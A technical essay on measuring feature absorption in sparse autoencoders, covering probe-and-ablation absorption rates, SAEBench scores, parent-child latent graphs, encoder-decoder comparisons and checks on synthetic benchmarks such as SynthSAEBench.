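Switching off latent 1085 on "short" lowered m by more than 6, while every other latent had an effect well below 0.5. This alone does not show that the spelling component was responsible, since the latent also carries whatever else the model represents about the word "short". Chanin and colleagues therefore removed the probe direction from the latent's decoder direction and repeated the ablation. We can write the decoder direction as

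d = (d·p)p + r

where r is the part at right angles to the probe. The first ablation removes both parts and the second removes only r. In the second, the latent no longer had a significant effect, so the model's answer depended on the part of latent 1085 along the probe direction.

For penguins, a suitable prompt might end "a penguin is a kind of", with m as the score for "bird" minus the average score for "mammal", "fish", "reptile" and "insect". The second ablation is harder to interpret here. If it removes everything specific to penguins and the model still answers "bird", the bird direction was enough by itself. If the answer changes, later layers may have been inferring "bird" from the animal being a penguin. The model could in principle also recall the first letter of "short" from the word's identity, but the experiment showed no sign of this. Such recall seems much more likely with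 animals, so it is worth adding a third ablation that removes only (d·p)p and leaves the rest of the latent.

### The absorption rate

To measure absorption across a whole SAE, Chanin and colleagues turned the procedure into a single number:

absorption rate = number of absorptions ÷ number of inputs that the probe correctly accepts

A token counts as an absorption if it meets all of these conditions:

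- The probe classifies it correctly, and every latent in the general group is off.
- The latent whose removal lowers m the most has a cosine similarity with the probe above 0.025.
- That latent's effect is at least 1.0 larger than the next largest.

Ablating every latent separately would take too long, so they estimated the effects with integrated gradients, a method that adds up the output's sensitivity to each latent as its activation rises from a baseline. If a letter had more than 200 misses, they tested a random sample of 200.

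They chose the thresholds by inspecting cases, and describe them as midpoints of ranges that give similar results. The cosine threshold mainly filters out latents unrelated to the letter before the slow ablation step, and any value between 0 and 0.05 would work. Most absorbing latents had similarities between about 0.05 and 0.15. The required lead could be anywhere from 0.5 to 3.0. These ranges come from spelling in one model, so an auditor who tests birds should repeat the inspection on some bird cases.

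The overall absorption rate, like average recall, can hide a failure concentrated in one subclass. Suppose the probe accepts 190 of the 200 texts for each of our ten subclasses, and ablation confirms absorption in 150 penguin texts and no others. The overall rate is 150 ÷ 1,900, or 7.9 per cent, but the rate for penguins is 150 ÷ 190, or 79 per cent.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, whatever its width or L0. These included the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and SAEs they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, the absorption rate was higher in wider SAEs and in those with a lower L0, as the sparsity account predicts, but it showed no clear pattern across layers.

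The rates also varied widely between letters, and different SAEs absorbed different letters. An SAE's average score is a poor guide to any one of its latents, so a "bird" latent needs its own test even if the SAE scores well overall.

For each token, an editing experiment in the same study switched off the latent for the true first letter and set the latent for another letter to its usual activation. In the best SAEs, this often changed the model's answer to the new letter, but the effect was complete for some tokens and absent for others. Absorption could explain part of this variation, because switching off a general latent does nothing on a token where it was already inactive.

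### SAEBench's version

The absorption rate is conservative. It counts only cases with one dominant absorbing latent and a completely silent general latent. Karvonen and colleagues found that in some SAEs, most absorption didn't fit this description, because the general latent still fired weakly, several latents shared the direction, or both. Their benchmark replaces ablation with the amount of the probe direction that each latent contributes. For inputs that the probe classifies correctly, let M be the total contribution of the general latents and A the total from other latents with positive contributions. If M is less than x·p, and A is at least a chosen fraction of x·p, then

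absorption score = A ÷ (A + M)

All other inputs score 0, and the result for the SAE is the average over the inputs that the probe classifies correctly.

Suppose x·p is 10 for a penguin text, the "bird" latent contributes 2 and the "penguin" latent contributes 6. The score is 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75. The absorption rate would count this text as showing no absorption, because the "bird" latent fired. The newer score also works in late layers and doesn't need a prompt that makes the model state the class in one word. Unlike the absorption rate, however, it doesn't provide evidence that the model uses the direction.

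The score depends heavily on the benchmark's settings, which by default put no lower limit on A, on the cosine similarity or on the number of absorbing latents. If the "bird" latent contributes 8 and thirty unrelated latents contribute 0.05 each through chance overlap, the score is 1.5 ÷ 9.5 = 0.16, although nothing has absorbed the feature. The problem is more serious when the general latent is inactive and the others contribute only 0.5 in total. The score is then 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1, the maximum, even though 95 per cent of the bird direction is missing from the reconstruction. The SAE has failed to learn the latent or has a large reconstruction error, but the score is the same as for complete absorption.

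Other studies have used stricter settings. *AbsTopK* (2025) requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.025 and a share of at least 40 per cent. *AdaptiveK* (2025) describes two outputs, the average score and a full absorption rate, which counts only inputs where the general latents are off and a single other latent dominates. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, report both, with a different cosine threshold for each.

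| Measure | General latents | Minimum cosine with probe | Absorbing latents | Required effect or share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chanin and colleagues, absorption rate | all off | 0.025 | one | ablation effect at least 1.0 above the next |
| Karvonen and colleagues, default score | may fire | none | any number | none |
| Dalili and Mahdavi, mean absorption | may fire | 0.1 | up to three | 40% of x·p |
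| Dalili and Mahdavi, full absorption | all off | 0.025 | one | 40% of x·p |

The difference between the last two rows affects the scores. In Dalili and Mahdavi's TopK SAEs with an L0 of 60, full absorption for first letters was 22.0 per cent and mean absorption was 11.6 per cent. If both measures used the same cosine threshold, the mean could not be lower than the full absorption rate, because every fully absorbed input would count as 1 in the mean. A threshold of 0.1 excludes many typical absorbing latents, and the latent for "short" would only just pass. Absorption scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if their settings match.

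On Gemma 2 2B, Karvonen and colleagues confirmed that absorption falls as L0 rises and worsens with width in most designs. On the smaller Pythia-160M, the tests that rely on labelled concepts gave substantially different patterns. They suspect that the smaller model represents concepts such as spelling less well, which is another reason to check the probe before attributing a failure to the SAE.

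### From spelling to meaning

First-letter classes have clear labels and no atypical members, unlike most classes that people want to detect. A token's first letter also stays the same in every context, while a penguin can appear in a text as a bird, a zoo exhibit or a hockey player.

Dalili and Mahdavi provide the most direct evidence on categories defined by meaning. They tested ten concept families in GPT-2 small: weekdays, months, countries, US cities, numbers, colours, directions, seasons, languages and animals. Each family had between 4 and 16 members. They took natural mentions of the members from the Pile, a large collection of text, and trained a probe to distinguish each family from background tokens. They then selected the general latents with sparse probes and computed absorption as they had for first letters.

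The table shows results for SAEs with 24,576 latents and an L0 of 120, averaged over three seeds. A Matryoshka SAE trains small dictionaries nested inside larger ones. Dalili and Mahdavi's own design, SASA, switches latents on and off in groups of six. For concept families, they scored each SASA group as one unit.

| Design | First letters, mean (%) | First letters, full (%) | Families, mean (%) | Families, full (%) |
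|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 21.7 | 22.8 | 52.7 | 25.0 |
| BatchTopK | 25.3 | 21.4 | 55.2 | 29.6 |
| Matryoshka | 37.5 | 35.0 | 46.4 | 25.2 |
| SASA | 11.3 | 8.7 | 23.9 | 10.9 |

In the three standard designs, the general latents did not activate and another latent carried much of the family direction in at least a quarter of the cases that the probe got right. The pattern therefore also occurs outside spelling. Mean scores were about twice as high for families as for first letters in TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, though the TopK figure is imprecise because it varied widely between seeds (a standard deviation of 18 points).

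The ranking of the designs on first letters does not carry over to families. Matryoshka SAEs were the worst of the four on first letters, although Karvonen and colleagues had found them best on that task in Gemma 2 2B. On families, they had the lowest mean absorption of the three standard designs. A good spelling score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE will do well on animals, even within one language model.

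L0 also affected the two measures differently. As L0 rose from 60 to 240, mean family absorption in BatchTopK SAEs increased from 48.8 to 65.9 per cent, and it also rose in the other designs. In TopK SAEs, however, full absorption fell from 27.1 to 20.6 per cent. A higher L0 may let more latents share the family direction, which would raise the mean score even when the general latent is silent less often. Full absorption is therefore more relevant for an auditor concerned about silent latents.

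These figures probably include some failures of another kind. Suppose an SAE has a latent for each country but none for countries in general. The sparse probe will select some of the single-country latents as the "general" ones, and the rest may count as absorbing latents because each contains part of the country direction. But this SAE has no general "country" latent whose label could mislead anyone. Measuring recall separately for each country would distinguish the two cases, because a true general latent fires on most countries and misses a few, while a latent for France fires only on France.

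The probes also had an easier task than the one recommended above. The training and test halves both contained examples of every member, so the probes did not have to generalise to a new weekday or animal. SASA's advantage also calls for some caution, because a group of six latents can cover a family in more ways than a single latent can. With groups of two, its mean family absorption rose from 23.9 to 43.4 per cent, close to the Matryoshka result.

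Other tests of meaning are more encouraging but less specific. Peng and colleagues tested word prefixes and hierarchies of places and species in embedding models. SAEs with about 65,000 or 131,000 latents recovered every level best. They count a concept's activations as recovered if some latent has a high F1 at some threshold. A "bird" latent could meet this criterion while missing a rare subclass.

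*Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) selected a group of latents for each part of speech and checked on new text whether at least one of them fired. Recall was mostly 0.95 or higher, but precision was limited. Adding a latent to such a group can never lower recall, so high recall is easier to achieve this way. The check would also miss cases where a general latent didn't fire but a more specific one in the group did.

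For images, Grandien and colleagues found both complete and soft absorption in hierarchies of meaningful concepts. None of these studies combines a probe trained without the subclass, recall measured for each subclass, and an ablation, so it is still unknown how often a latent like "bird" fails to activate on a whole subclass.

### How the test can mislead

**The probe may have learned a correlate.** If all the training birds live in gardens, the probe may detect gardens and reject penguins. The auditor would then wrongly excuse the latent's failure to fire on penguins. If the non-birds are all furniture and vehicles, the probe may detect animals, and it will accept penguins whether or not the model represents them as birds. Leaving penguins out of training doesn't prevent either mistake. Testing the probe on seals in the same settings as the penguins can reveal the second. If it accepts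 95 per cent of penguins and 90 per cent of seals, its acceptance of penguins is almost no evidence that the model represents them as birds. Another check is to remove the probe direction from the model's activations on sparrow texts, without using the SAE. If the model still answers "bird" as confidently as before, the probe has probably found a direction that the model does not use for this purpose, or the model has other ways to reach the answer.

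**The auditor may have selected the wrong latent.** A "garden bird" latent can easily score best if the test set contains many garden birds. Low recall on gulls, ostriches and ducks, as well as penguins, will usually reveal this mistake. The auditor could also make the opposite mistake and select an "animal" latent, which has high recall on every bird but also fires on seals. The auditor should therefore report precision against similar non-birds alongside recall for each subclass.

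**Several latents may share the direction.** Suppose a "penguin", an "Antarctica" and a "zoo" latent each supply 30 per cent of the bird direction in one text. No latent reaches a share of 40 per cent or has a dominant effect when switched off, so the text does not count towards the absorption rate. Chanin and colleagues suggest adding up the shares of the N largest contributors, but they did not do so themselves because they saw no principled way to choose N. An auditor can compute the total for several values of N and then switch the same latents off together. This may still miss some latents, because different ones can supply the direction in different texts.

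Some misses may have no absorbing latent. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) examined latents that stop firing when an adjective makes a prompt more specific. If absorption were the main cause, Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce it, should lose latents at a different rate, but the pattern was broadly the same across SAE designs. This result is suggestive but not decisive, because Matryoshka SAEs still have absorption. It is still a good reason to include sparrow texts with equally specific descriptions. If the "bird" latent fails to fire on "a small speckled sparrow" as often as on "a penguin", the cause may be the specificity of the text rather than anything particular to penguins.

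**Ablation stops working in late layers.** In the spelling task, attention (the mechanism that copies information between tokens) moves the first letter from the word to the position of the answer at around layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B. After that, removing a latent at the word has little effect, even if the latent carries much of the probe direction. Chanin and colleagues therefore restricted their absorption rate to layers 0 to 17. The layer may differ for birds, and an auditor can find it by replacing the activation at "penguin" with one from a non-bird, layer by layer, until the answer no longer changes. Beyond that layer, the auditor can still measure a latent's share of the probe direction, but an ablation effect of zero is not evidence against absorption.

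## Searching for missed subclasses without labels

The labelled test finds gaps only in subclasses that someone thought to list, and for a latent labelled "harmful request", no expert can be sure of having listed every kind. But the SAE also contains thousands of narrower latents. If one of them has taken over the general direction, the texts on which it fires show which subclass is missing. We can therefore search for pairs of latents, one general and one specific, and name the subclass afterwards.

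### A graph of parents and children

The usual way to find such pairs is to ask how often one latent fires when another does. Grandien and colleagues built their hierarchies like this:

1. Run the SAE on 500,000 inputs and drop latents that fire on fewer than 20 of them.
2. For each pair, add up the child's activation on the inputs where both latents fire, and divide by the child's total activation.
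3. Draw a link from parent to child if the result is at least 0.9.
4. Remove top-level latents with fewer than five descendants. Also remove any latent whose children make up 5 per cent or more of the dictionary, since such latents are often noisy and almost always on.
5. Remove shortcuts. If "animal" leads to "bird" and "bird" to "penguin", the direct link from "animal" to "penguin" goes.

This method cannot find the worst cases of missed subclasses. If the "penguin" latent has fully absorbed the bird direction, it never fires together with the "bird" latent, so their activation implication score is 0 and the graph has no link between them. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 or 0.1 would not add the link. The graph also looks cleaner without these cases, because the threshold keeps only links with high scores.

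A link that passes the threshold can also contain a missed subclass. *When Trees Are Not Enough* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a latent in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B that responds to mentions of the appellant in a lawsuit. It has three parents, which respond to appeals in court, to words such as "appeal" and "appellant", and to parties in litigation. All three were active on 442 of the child's 484 firings, or 91 per cent. At least one parent was inactive on the other 42. These firings are probably noise if they are scattered, but if they all concern one kind of appeal, that kind may be a subclass that one of the parents misses.

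### Soft absorption in image data

Grandien and colleagues wanted to know whether the links that do survive behave like a hierarchy. Besides activation implication, they set three requirements for how parents and children should fire:

- **Activation dominance:** when both fire, the parent should usually be at least as strong as the child. The score is the share of such inputs on which it is.
- **Refinement frequency:** when the parent fires, at least one of its children should often fire too.
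- **Conditional correlation:** on inputs where at least one child fires, the parent's activation should rise with that of its strongest child. The score is a rank correlation.

They also required children to be more specific than their parents and similar to each other. They measured how specific a latent is by the similarity of the images that activate it. On ImageNet's human-made hierarchy, this measure ranked the child as more specific than its parent in 94 per cent of links.

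They applied these tests to six types of SAE: a standard TopK SAE and five designs that encourage or impose a hierarchy. Most of the resulting graphs were shallow. The TopK SAE's graph included about a third of its 6,144 latents, but only about 80 were at the third level or below. One Matryoshka design had about 1,150 latents at those levels. A design that reconstructs its input step by step produced no links on one set of image vectors, probably because its latents rarely fire together when their directions are similar. Another design had a fixed hierarchy of 361 parents with 16 children each. Its latents fired together as intended, but the children were usually less specific than their parents and often had no recognisable meaning.

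In the TopK SAE, children were mostly more specific than their parents and resembled their siblings, but the strengths of parent and child were inconsistent. Every type of SAE that produced a graph also had many groups with a negative conditional correlation, in which the parent grew weaker as its children grew stronger. Grandien and colleagues call this soft absorption.

Partial absorption in Chanin and colleagues' toy model suggests how a "bird" latent could fire more weakly on clearer penguins. In that model, the "penguin" latent supplied about 0.78 units of d(bird), which left 0.22 for the "bird" latent. If the penguin feature were half as strong and its latent scaled with it, the "penguin" latent would supply only 0.39 units and leave 0.61. The model represents a bird equally strongly in both cases, but a filter that requires a "bird" activation above 0.5 would miss the clearest penguins.

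Neither dominance nor correlation proves absorption in a single pair. In Grandien and colleagues' example, a picture of an egg, the model may have higher confidence that the picture shows an egg than that the egg belongs to a chicken. The parent latent can then be weaker than the child latent without absorption. To separate this explanation from absorption, we need an estimate, independent of the parent latent's activation, of how strongly the model represents the parent concept.

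### From images to text

Two of the three sources of vectors, CLIP and DINOv2, produce one vector for a whole image. A racket, a player and a court therefore share a vector, and latents can fire together just because things appear in the same scenes. One learned group, for instance, combined birds in flight with the moon and plants. An SAE for text reads one token at a time, so its false links will have different causes. CLIP also learned from captions, which probably explains why swimming pools and billiards tables were grouped under one "pool" latent.

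The third source, activations at image-patch positions inside Gemma 4 E2B, is closer to text because Gemma is a language model that also accepts images. The main patterns were similar for all three sources, which suggests they come more from how SAEs are trained than from the vectors. The explanation of soft absorption also does not depend on images, and Karvonen and colleagues found general latents that fire weakly in text SAEs. We should therefore expect soft absorption in a text SAE, but not at the same rate or with the same ranking of designs. Text SAEs are often much wider than 6,144 latents, and width tends to make absorption worse.

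### When co-firing finds the wrong parent

Conditional activation also creates false links. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) use the term *activation coverage* for the requirement that a child fires only with its parent, and argue that meeting it is necessary but not sufficient for a true link. They worked mainly with SAEs for layer 5 of GPT-2 small.

Their simplest counterexample is a latent that fires on about 20 per cent of tokens and has no recognisable meaning. Its decoder direction is close to the direction in which the model's activations vary most. Most of the interpretable latents had perfect coverage with it, so this criterion would make it their parent. Frequency alone can't explain this, since a latent that fired on a random fifth of tokens would have a coverage of only about 0.2. This latent must fire systematically where the interpretable ones do.

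The other counterexample is a latent for time, which fires on words such as "today", "morning" and the names of weekdays. Coverage gave it some sensible children, including one for "Monday", but also one that fires on "Republican" and "Democrat". The time latent was only faintly active on those political words, but coverage counts all activations above zero equally. The weighting in Grandien and colleagues' method does not solve this, because it uses the child's activation strength, not the parent's.

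Both counterexamples come from Tree SAEs, where a latent can fire only when its assigned parent does, so this constraint may have produced some of the perfect coverage. But Cao and colleagues also found an unrelated child with coverage of 0.98 in a Matryoshka SAE. In a TopK SAE, by contrast, all five high-coverage children they examined for one latent were related to it.

Their remedy is a second requirement, the *reconstruction condition*. It asks whether the parent's decoder direction helps to build the child's concept:

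reconstruction score = min(d\*·d(child latent), d\*·d(parent latent))

Here d(…) is a latent's decoder direction and d\* is the direction of the child's concept in the model, all of length 1. To estimate d\*, Cao and colleagues train a linear probe to predict when the child latent fires. The labels are the SAE's firings, so nobody has to label text. In their large-scale test, a pair passed if both decoder directions were among the five in the dictionary most closely aligned with the probe.

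The reconstruction condition is not sufficient alone. For the "Monday" latent, the time latent's decoder direction was only the third most aligned with the probe. The second was a latent for number prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly", which would be a poor parent even though "Mon" shares letters with "Monday". Cao and colleagues use this case to argue for keeping coverage as well.

Shen and colleagues built a graph from a plain, already trained SAE for layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and put a sample of its proposed links through three checks. The link had to predict firing on new data, the child had to improve the reconstruction beyond what its parents provided, and a language model had to judge the labels to be a sensible pair of general and specific concepts. Only 41 per cent of the links passed all three. Their own training method raised this to 70 per cent, but it also requires parents to fire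 with their children, so it cannot link a pair that is already fully absorbed.

### Three pairs compared

An invented example shows how the two conditions work together. Suppose we run an SAE on a million tokens and the "bird" latent fires on 20,000 of them. Three possible children each fire on 2,000 tokens. "Robin" is a true child. "Penguin" has absorbed the bird direction. "Golf scores" fires on words such as "birdie", "eagle" and "albatross", where the model represents a bird with a strength of 0.1 instead of 1.

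For simplicity, the features are at right angles, and we estimate d\* as the average vector where the child fires minus the average vector elsewhere.

| Possible child | Child fires | "bird" also fires | Coverage | "bird" activation when both fire | Reconstruction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| robin | 2,000 | 1,940 | 0.97 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| penguin | 2,000 | 0 | 0 | none | 0.70 |
| golf scores | 2,000 | 1,900 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.08 |

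For robins, d\* points along 0.98·d(bird) + d(robin), because other tokens contain about 0.02 units of d(bird) on average. Its cosine similarity is 0.70 with the "bird" decoder direction and 0.71 with the "robin" one, so the score is 0.70, the lower of the two. For penguins, the cosine similarity with "bird" is again 0.70. For golf, only 0.08 units of d(bird) remain after the subtraction.

A graph based on coverage alone includes robins and golf scores. Adding the reconstruction condition removes golf, which gives the right parent for robins but still leaves penguins out. To find missed subclasses, we have to look for pairs that pass reconstruction but fail coverage, and only the penguin pair does both. Cao and colleagues did not use their condition this way, but the search follows from their definitions.

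Failing the coverage condition is weak evidence of a missed subclass unless the other condition is also met. By chance, "bird" would fire on 2 per cent of the penguin tokens, or 40, so a count of zero is well below chance. But a "Tuesday" latent would also almost never fire on the same token as "bird", because a word rarely refers to both.

The search takes less compute if it compares decoder directions instead of using a probe. In this example, the decoder directions of "bird" and "robin" are at right angles, while those of "bird" and "penguin" have a cosine similarity of 0.71. An auditor can therefore list the latents whose decoder directions overlap with that of "bird" and keep those that rarely fire at the same time as the "bird" latent.

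### Other causes of overlapping decoder directions

Real overlaps are much smaller than 0.71. Most absorbing latents in the first-letter task had a cosine similarity with the probe of only 0.05 to 0.15. By chance, about 130 of 16,384 latents with random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions would also exceed 0.05. A cut-off of 0.1 would remove nearly all of these chance overlaps, but also many absorbing latents. It helps to multiply the overlap by the specific latent's activation, as in the labelled test, and compare the result with the general latent's usual activation.

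Ordinary feature splitting produces the same pattern even when there is no gap. If "bird" has split into "songbird" and "seabird", both decoder directions contain d(bird) and the latents rarely fire together. Suvorikova and colleagues proved that similarity between decoder directions and similarity between firings can vary independently. In their idealised model of splitting, for example, two latents have identical decoder directions but never fire on the same input.

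Their method of comparing SAEs helps locate a gap but does not explain it, because in their models both splitting and absorption can divide the activity of one SAE's "bird" latent between two latents in another SAE. The auditor still has to read the texts that activate those two latents to tell which has happened.

Two specific latents can also form a pair. If "sparrow" and "penguin" have absorbed the bird direction equally, their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5 and they rarely fire together. Neither is the general latent, but their overlap suggests that there may be one with several gaps.

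An L0 that is too low spreads shared components much more widely. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, built artificial data with five features, of which two were active on average. They started an SAE from the correct solution but allowed it only 1.8 active latents per input, and training moved it away from that solution. One feature was positively correlated with each of the other four, and the latents for those four all acquired a component of it. When the correlation was negative, they acquired a negative component. In a larger model with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE with an L0 of 5 had a reconstruction error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct directions at the same L0, so mixing the features lowered the loss.

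An auditor can test for this with the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder directions. In the artificial data, this average was lowest at the true L0. A single value is hard to interpret, so the auditor needs several SAEs trained on the same activations with different L0. If the L0 of the SAE under test is well below the one with the lowest average, overlaps with "bird" are weak evidence of absorption. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso believe that the L0 of most commonly used SAEs is too low.

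### When encoder and decoder disagree

Absorption also makes a single latent's encoder and decoder directions differ. In the toy model, the two directions of the absorbed "bird" latent have a cosine similarity of 0.71, because only the encoder subtracts d(penguin). If the encoder subtracted three subclass directions equally, the similarity would be 0.50, and with eight it would be 0.33. Hedging does not cause this difference. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues say that when a "penguin" latent is added to an SAE that already has a "bird" latent, absorption should add a negative penguin component to the "bird" encoder and leave its decoder unchanged. An auditor who can continue training the SAE could add latents and watch for this change.

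How much disagreement is suspicious depends on the SAE. A value of 0.71 would stand out against the median of 0.94 that Zhang and colleagues reported for Pythia-160m in *HiPACE*. But even at 0.94, the encoder could subtract 0.36 units of other directions for each unit of its own. That subtraction could be a partial exception for one subclass or many tiny corrections.

Several of these corrections are harmless. Feature directions overlap in superposition, so an encoder may subtract a neighbouring feature to avoid firing on it by mistake. Cao and colleagues also derived that a child's encoder turns away from its parent's decoder direction even in a true pair. For a child and parent whose decoder directions have a similarity k, the child's encoder direction becomes roughly

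e(child) ≈ d(child) − k·d(parent)

This makes the child's encoder a poor substitute for d\*, since the encoder is nearly at right angles to the parent's decoder direction in both good and bad pairs. But it hardly affects the similarity between the child's own encoder and decoder. The average k was 0.06 among high-coverage pairs in their TopK SAE, which lowers that similarity only to about 0.998.

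A latent may also need its encoder to detect one thing and its decoder to write another. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compared encoder directions with the vectors a model uses for incoming words, and decoder directions with those it uses to predict the next word. In Llama 3.1 8B, many early latents had encoders that matched a recognisable group of words but decoders that matched none. Many late latents showed the reverse. Some of this difference arises because Llama uses different vectors for reading and predicting words. In Gemma 2, which uses the same vectors for both, encoders and decoders were closely aligned. It is therefore best to compare a latent with others from the same SAE and layer.

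The direction of the difference between a latent's encoder and decoder is more informative than its size, because it can help identify missed subclasses. We can scale the encoder direction so that its dot product with the decoder direction is 1, then subtract the decoder direction. For the absorbed "bird" latent, this leaves −d(penguin), the negative of the "penguin" latent's decoder direction. Latents whose decoder directions point opposite to this remainder are candidates for the missing subclasses, and the auditor can check whether they also overlap with "bird" and rarely fire with it. This doesn't work for SAEs with tied weights, where the encoder and decoder are the same. It may also fail for TopK SAEs, where other latents can push a general latent out of the top k even if its encoder subtracts nothing.

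### Searching the inputs directly

All these searches look for a specific latent, so they can't find a subclass that has none. An auditor can instead look for inputs on which the general latent's encoder and decoder give conflicting results. Absorption leaves the "bird" decoder direction intact, so that direction can be used to estimate the feature without labels. A penguin's vector extends 1 unit along it, as far as a sparrow's, but the latent's activation is 0. The auditor can rank tokens by how far their vectors extend along the decoder direction, keep those where the latent is off, and read the top few hundred.

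The same comparison helps with soft absorption. If the "bird" activation falls as the "penguin" activation rises, but the vector's projection onto the "bird" decoder direction stays the same, the model's representation of a bird has probably not weakened. For an egg that the model only vaguely connects with a chicken, both the "bird" activation and the projection would be low.

The estimate depends on the quality of the decoder direction. Hedging or a low L0 can mix concepts such as ice or zoos into the direction, and texts about ice would then rank highly even if they don't mention birds. Comparing the top-ranked silent texts with a random sample helps here. If a third of the top-ranked texts are about penguins and almost none of the random sample are, penguins are worth testing. If the top-ranked texts have no clear topic in common, the direction is probably too impure to use.

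For a "harmful request" latent, such a list might contain a cluster of friendly messages asking for help finding someone who has moved away. The auditor can find this subclass without having thought of it beforehand, but someone still has to decide whether it belongs to the class. If it does, the auditor can collect more examples and run the labelled test on them, using a probe trained on other kinds of harmful request.

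## Checking the test on synthetic data and judging its numbers

If the labelled test finds no missed subclass, either the "bird" latent covers every bird on the list or it misses some and the test is too weak to detect them. We can check whether the test detects gaps by running it on artificial activations, whose features we choose ourselves, because nobody knows for certain which features a language model's activations contain. We plant a gap in the latent's coverage and check that the test finds it, then remove the gap and check that the test reports none.

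High scores alone are not reassuring. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

### Results on SynthSAEBench

SynthSAEBench, by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, provides artificial activations at a realistic scale. It has 16,384 features, of which 10,880 belong to 128 trees, each with a root, four children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren. The other 5,504 are outside the trees. A child can be present only when its parent is, siblings never occur together, and a child is stronger when its parent is stronger. The most common feature is present in about 40 per cent of inputs and the rarest in 0.05 per cent. An average input contains about 34 features.

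The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. To compute F1, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compare when each latent fires with when the feature closest to its decoder direction is present. They also pair latents with features one to one and average the cosine similarity of the pairs. This average is labeled "direction match" in the table. Matching Pursuit SAEs, shown in the last row, select their active latents one at a time.

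| Design | F1 at L0 = 20 | F1 at L0 = 25 | Direction match at L0 = 25 | Variance explained at L0 = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.860 | 0.879 | 0.793 | 0.779 |
| JumpReLU | 0.824 | 0.732 | 0.753 | 0.795 |
| BatchTopK | 0.818 | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.792 |
| L1 | 0.578 | 0.556 | 0.604 | 0.765 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.444 | 0.446 | 0.693 | 0.835 |

Linear probes reached a mean F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so most of what the SAEs missed was available in the activations. Part of the gap between probes and SAEs may come from the scoring, since each probe had a threshold tuned for its feature, while a latent counted as firing whenever its activation was above zero.

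A higher L0 gave higher recall and lower precision, as in the first-letter tests on Gemma Scope. JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs did much better at an L0 of 20 than at 25, although an average input contains about 25 of the 4,096 most common features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute this to absorption. An SAE with absorption needs fewer than 25 latents for such an input, so at an L0 of 25 it may also activate latents whose features are absent.

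Reconstruction was a poor measure of SAE quality. Matching Pursuit SAEs explained the most variance but had the lowest F1, and they explained even more variance when feature directions overlapped more. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that these SAEs exploit the overlaps without learning the features. However, *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) found that Matching Pursuit SAEs recovered a small artificial hierarchy perfectly, while standard and BatchTopK SAEs showed absorption. Success on a dozen or so features is therefore weak evidence that an SAE will recover thousands.

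The ranking of designs also depends on the settings. Matryoshka SAEs stayed ahead on F1 when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the trees deeper or changed the correlations between features. But *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used its own settings to train four designs on SynthSAEBench, and Matryoshka SAEs came last. At k = 100, the average similarity between a feature and its closest latent was 0.375 for Matryoshka and 0.825 for TopK. The two results do not directly contradict each other, because this measure does not pair latents one to one and 100 active latents is about three times the number of features present.

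A method can also be fitted too closely to one artificial data set. The blog post *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* describes an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude tried changes to SAE training on SynthSAEBench and raised F1 from 0.88 to 0.97 within about two days. The post suggests that much of the gain may be specific to this data set, and tests on language models were inconclusive. An auditor who adjusts thresholds until a test works on one artificial hierarchy should therefore check it on another with different rates and overlaps.

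### Auditing the benchmarks themselves

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) used SynthSAEBench to check whether common quality scores measure quality. The audit examined how much scores from six SAEBench evaluations change when only the evaluation's random seed changes, whether they improve as an SAE trains, and whether they agree with the true features.

Five evaluations of the same Gemma Scope SAE differed widely in noise. For the most reliable, a version of sparse probing with 113 data sets, two single-run scores had to differ by only about 0.008 to indicate a real difference between SAEs. For one setting of targeted probe perturbation, which removes latents and checks whether this damages only the intended probe, the required difference was 0.083. That is nearly as large as the average score of 0.094, so a single run gives almost no information.

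At their largest settings, targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal (which measures how well removing latents corrects a biased probe) both gave barely trained SAEs better scores than fully trained ones. Chanin also trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each. On several metrics, a different variant scored best with each seed, so a researcher who used only one seed would have reported an essentially random result.

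The comparison with true features used 35 trained SAEs and a *perfect oracle*, an artificial SAE with the correct decoder directions and activations. Spurious correlation removal ranked the oracle below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs even at its standard setting. Sparse probing followed true quality reasonably well, but with 16 latents its accuracy on single features was above 0.99 for almost every SAE, which made it hard to distinguish good SAEs from mediocre ones.

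Chanin did not audit SAEBench's absorption score, because it diagnoses one failure and does not measure overall quality. The audit therefore did not measure how noisy the score is or how well it agrees with the truth. Scoring the oracle would be a useful first check because the oracle has no absorption, though chance overlaps might still give it a score above zero under the default settings.

### Adding exceptions to the hierarchy

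SynthSAEBench can't be the only check because its hierarchy has no exceptions. It has no feature like "flies", which is present with most children of a class but absent with one, and no child feature that weakens its parent.

Missed subclasses would also barely lower its average F1. Suppose that in each of the 128 trees, the root's latent never fired on one child that accounts for a tenth of the root's inputs. With perfect precision, each of these latents would have a recall of 0.90 and an F1 of 0.947. The average over 4,096 latents would fall by 128 × 0.053 ÷ 4,096 ≈ 0.002, about as much as it varies between seeds.

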